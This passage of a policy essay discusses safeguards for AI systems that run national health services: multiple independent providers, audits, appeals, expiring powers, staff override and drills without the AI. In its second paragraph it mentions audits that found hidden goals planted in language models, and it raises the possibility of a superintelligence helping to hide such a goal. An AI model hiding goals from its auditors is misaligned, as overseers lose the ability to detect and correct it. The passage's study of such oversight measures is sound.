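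Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties. The main argument for several providers is that their systems are unlikely to all fail at once. Suppose any one system has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops it. A single national system would leave the whole country without a manager once a century on average. If four systems each ran a quarter of the country, failures would be about four times as common but each would affect a quarter as many patients, so the average number affected would be the same. But if the faults were independent, the chance of all four failing in the same year would be one in 100 million, and when one failed, the others could take over some of its work.

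It is difficult to keep the systems independent. If all four used the same cloud company, and it had a 0.5% chance of failing, the chance of losing all four at once would be at least 0.5%. Models from different companies may also share biases. In audit tests, researchers have found hidden goals that other researchers had planted in language models. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auditors could find a goal that a superintelligence was helping to hide.

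Appeals help individuals, but they can fail to correct the rule behind a bad decision, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme. From early 2017 a tribunal found in case after case that averaging income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge the rulings, the tribunal did not publish them, and the scheme continued for more than two years. When a patient wins an appeal against an AI's decision, the health service should have to search for everyone else the same rule has affected. An outside body should also check a random sample of refusals, since most American patients who are refused treatment never appeal.

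Expiry dates work when renewing a power is difficult. Britain's Coronavirus Act gave most of its emergency powers a two-year limit, with a vote in Parliament every six months. MPs renewed the powers each time, and the main ones lapsed on schedule in March 2022. In the United States, a president can renew a national emergency alone, and one that began during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A health service should therefore require a fresh vote to keep each of the AI's powers. It also needs a working alternative at each vote, because MPs would not have a real choice if they knew that hospitals would stop the next day.

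The evidence on local override is mixed. Foege's improvisation in Nigeria supports it, as does the trial in Sierra Leone, which succeeded even though managers could refuse the AI's recommendations. But people often override software badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. The power to override is still useful as insurance against a disastrous order, even if everyday overrides make results slightly worse. A health service could let staff refuse any order, require a written reason, and publish how the refusals turned out.

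All the other safeguards depend on being able to run hospitals without the AI, and there is evidence that this ability can fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed too. But if a few months with a narrow tool can weaken a skill that doctors use every day, ten years with an AI manager could leave few people who know how to plan a region's intensive care.

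Hospitals can practise working without the AI. When criminals shut down the Irish health service's computers in May 2021, staff went back to pen and paper. They cancelled many appointments, and restoring the systems took about four months, but emergency departments stayed open. Regions could take turns running without the AI for a few days each year, starting with services where delays do little harm. Patients would get somewhat worse care on those days, and the drop would be larger the better the AI was, so a government would be under growing pressure to stop the drills.
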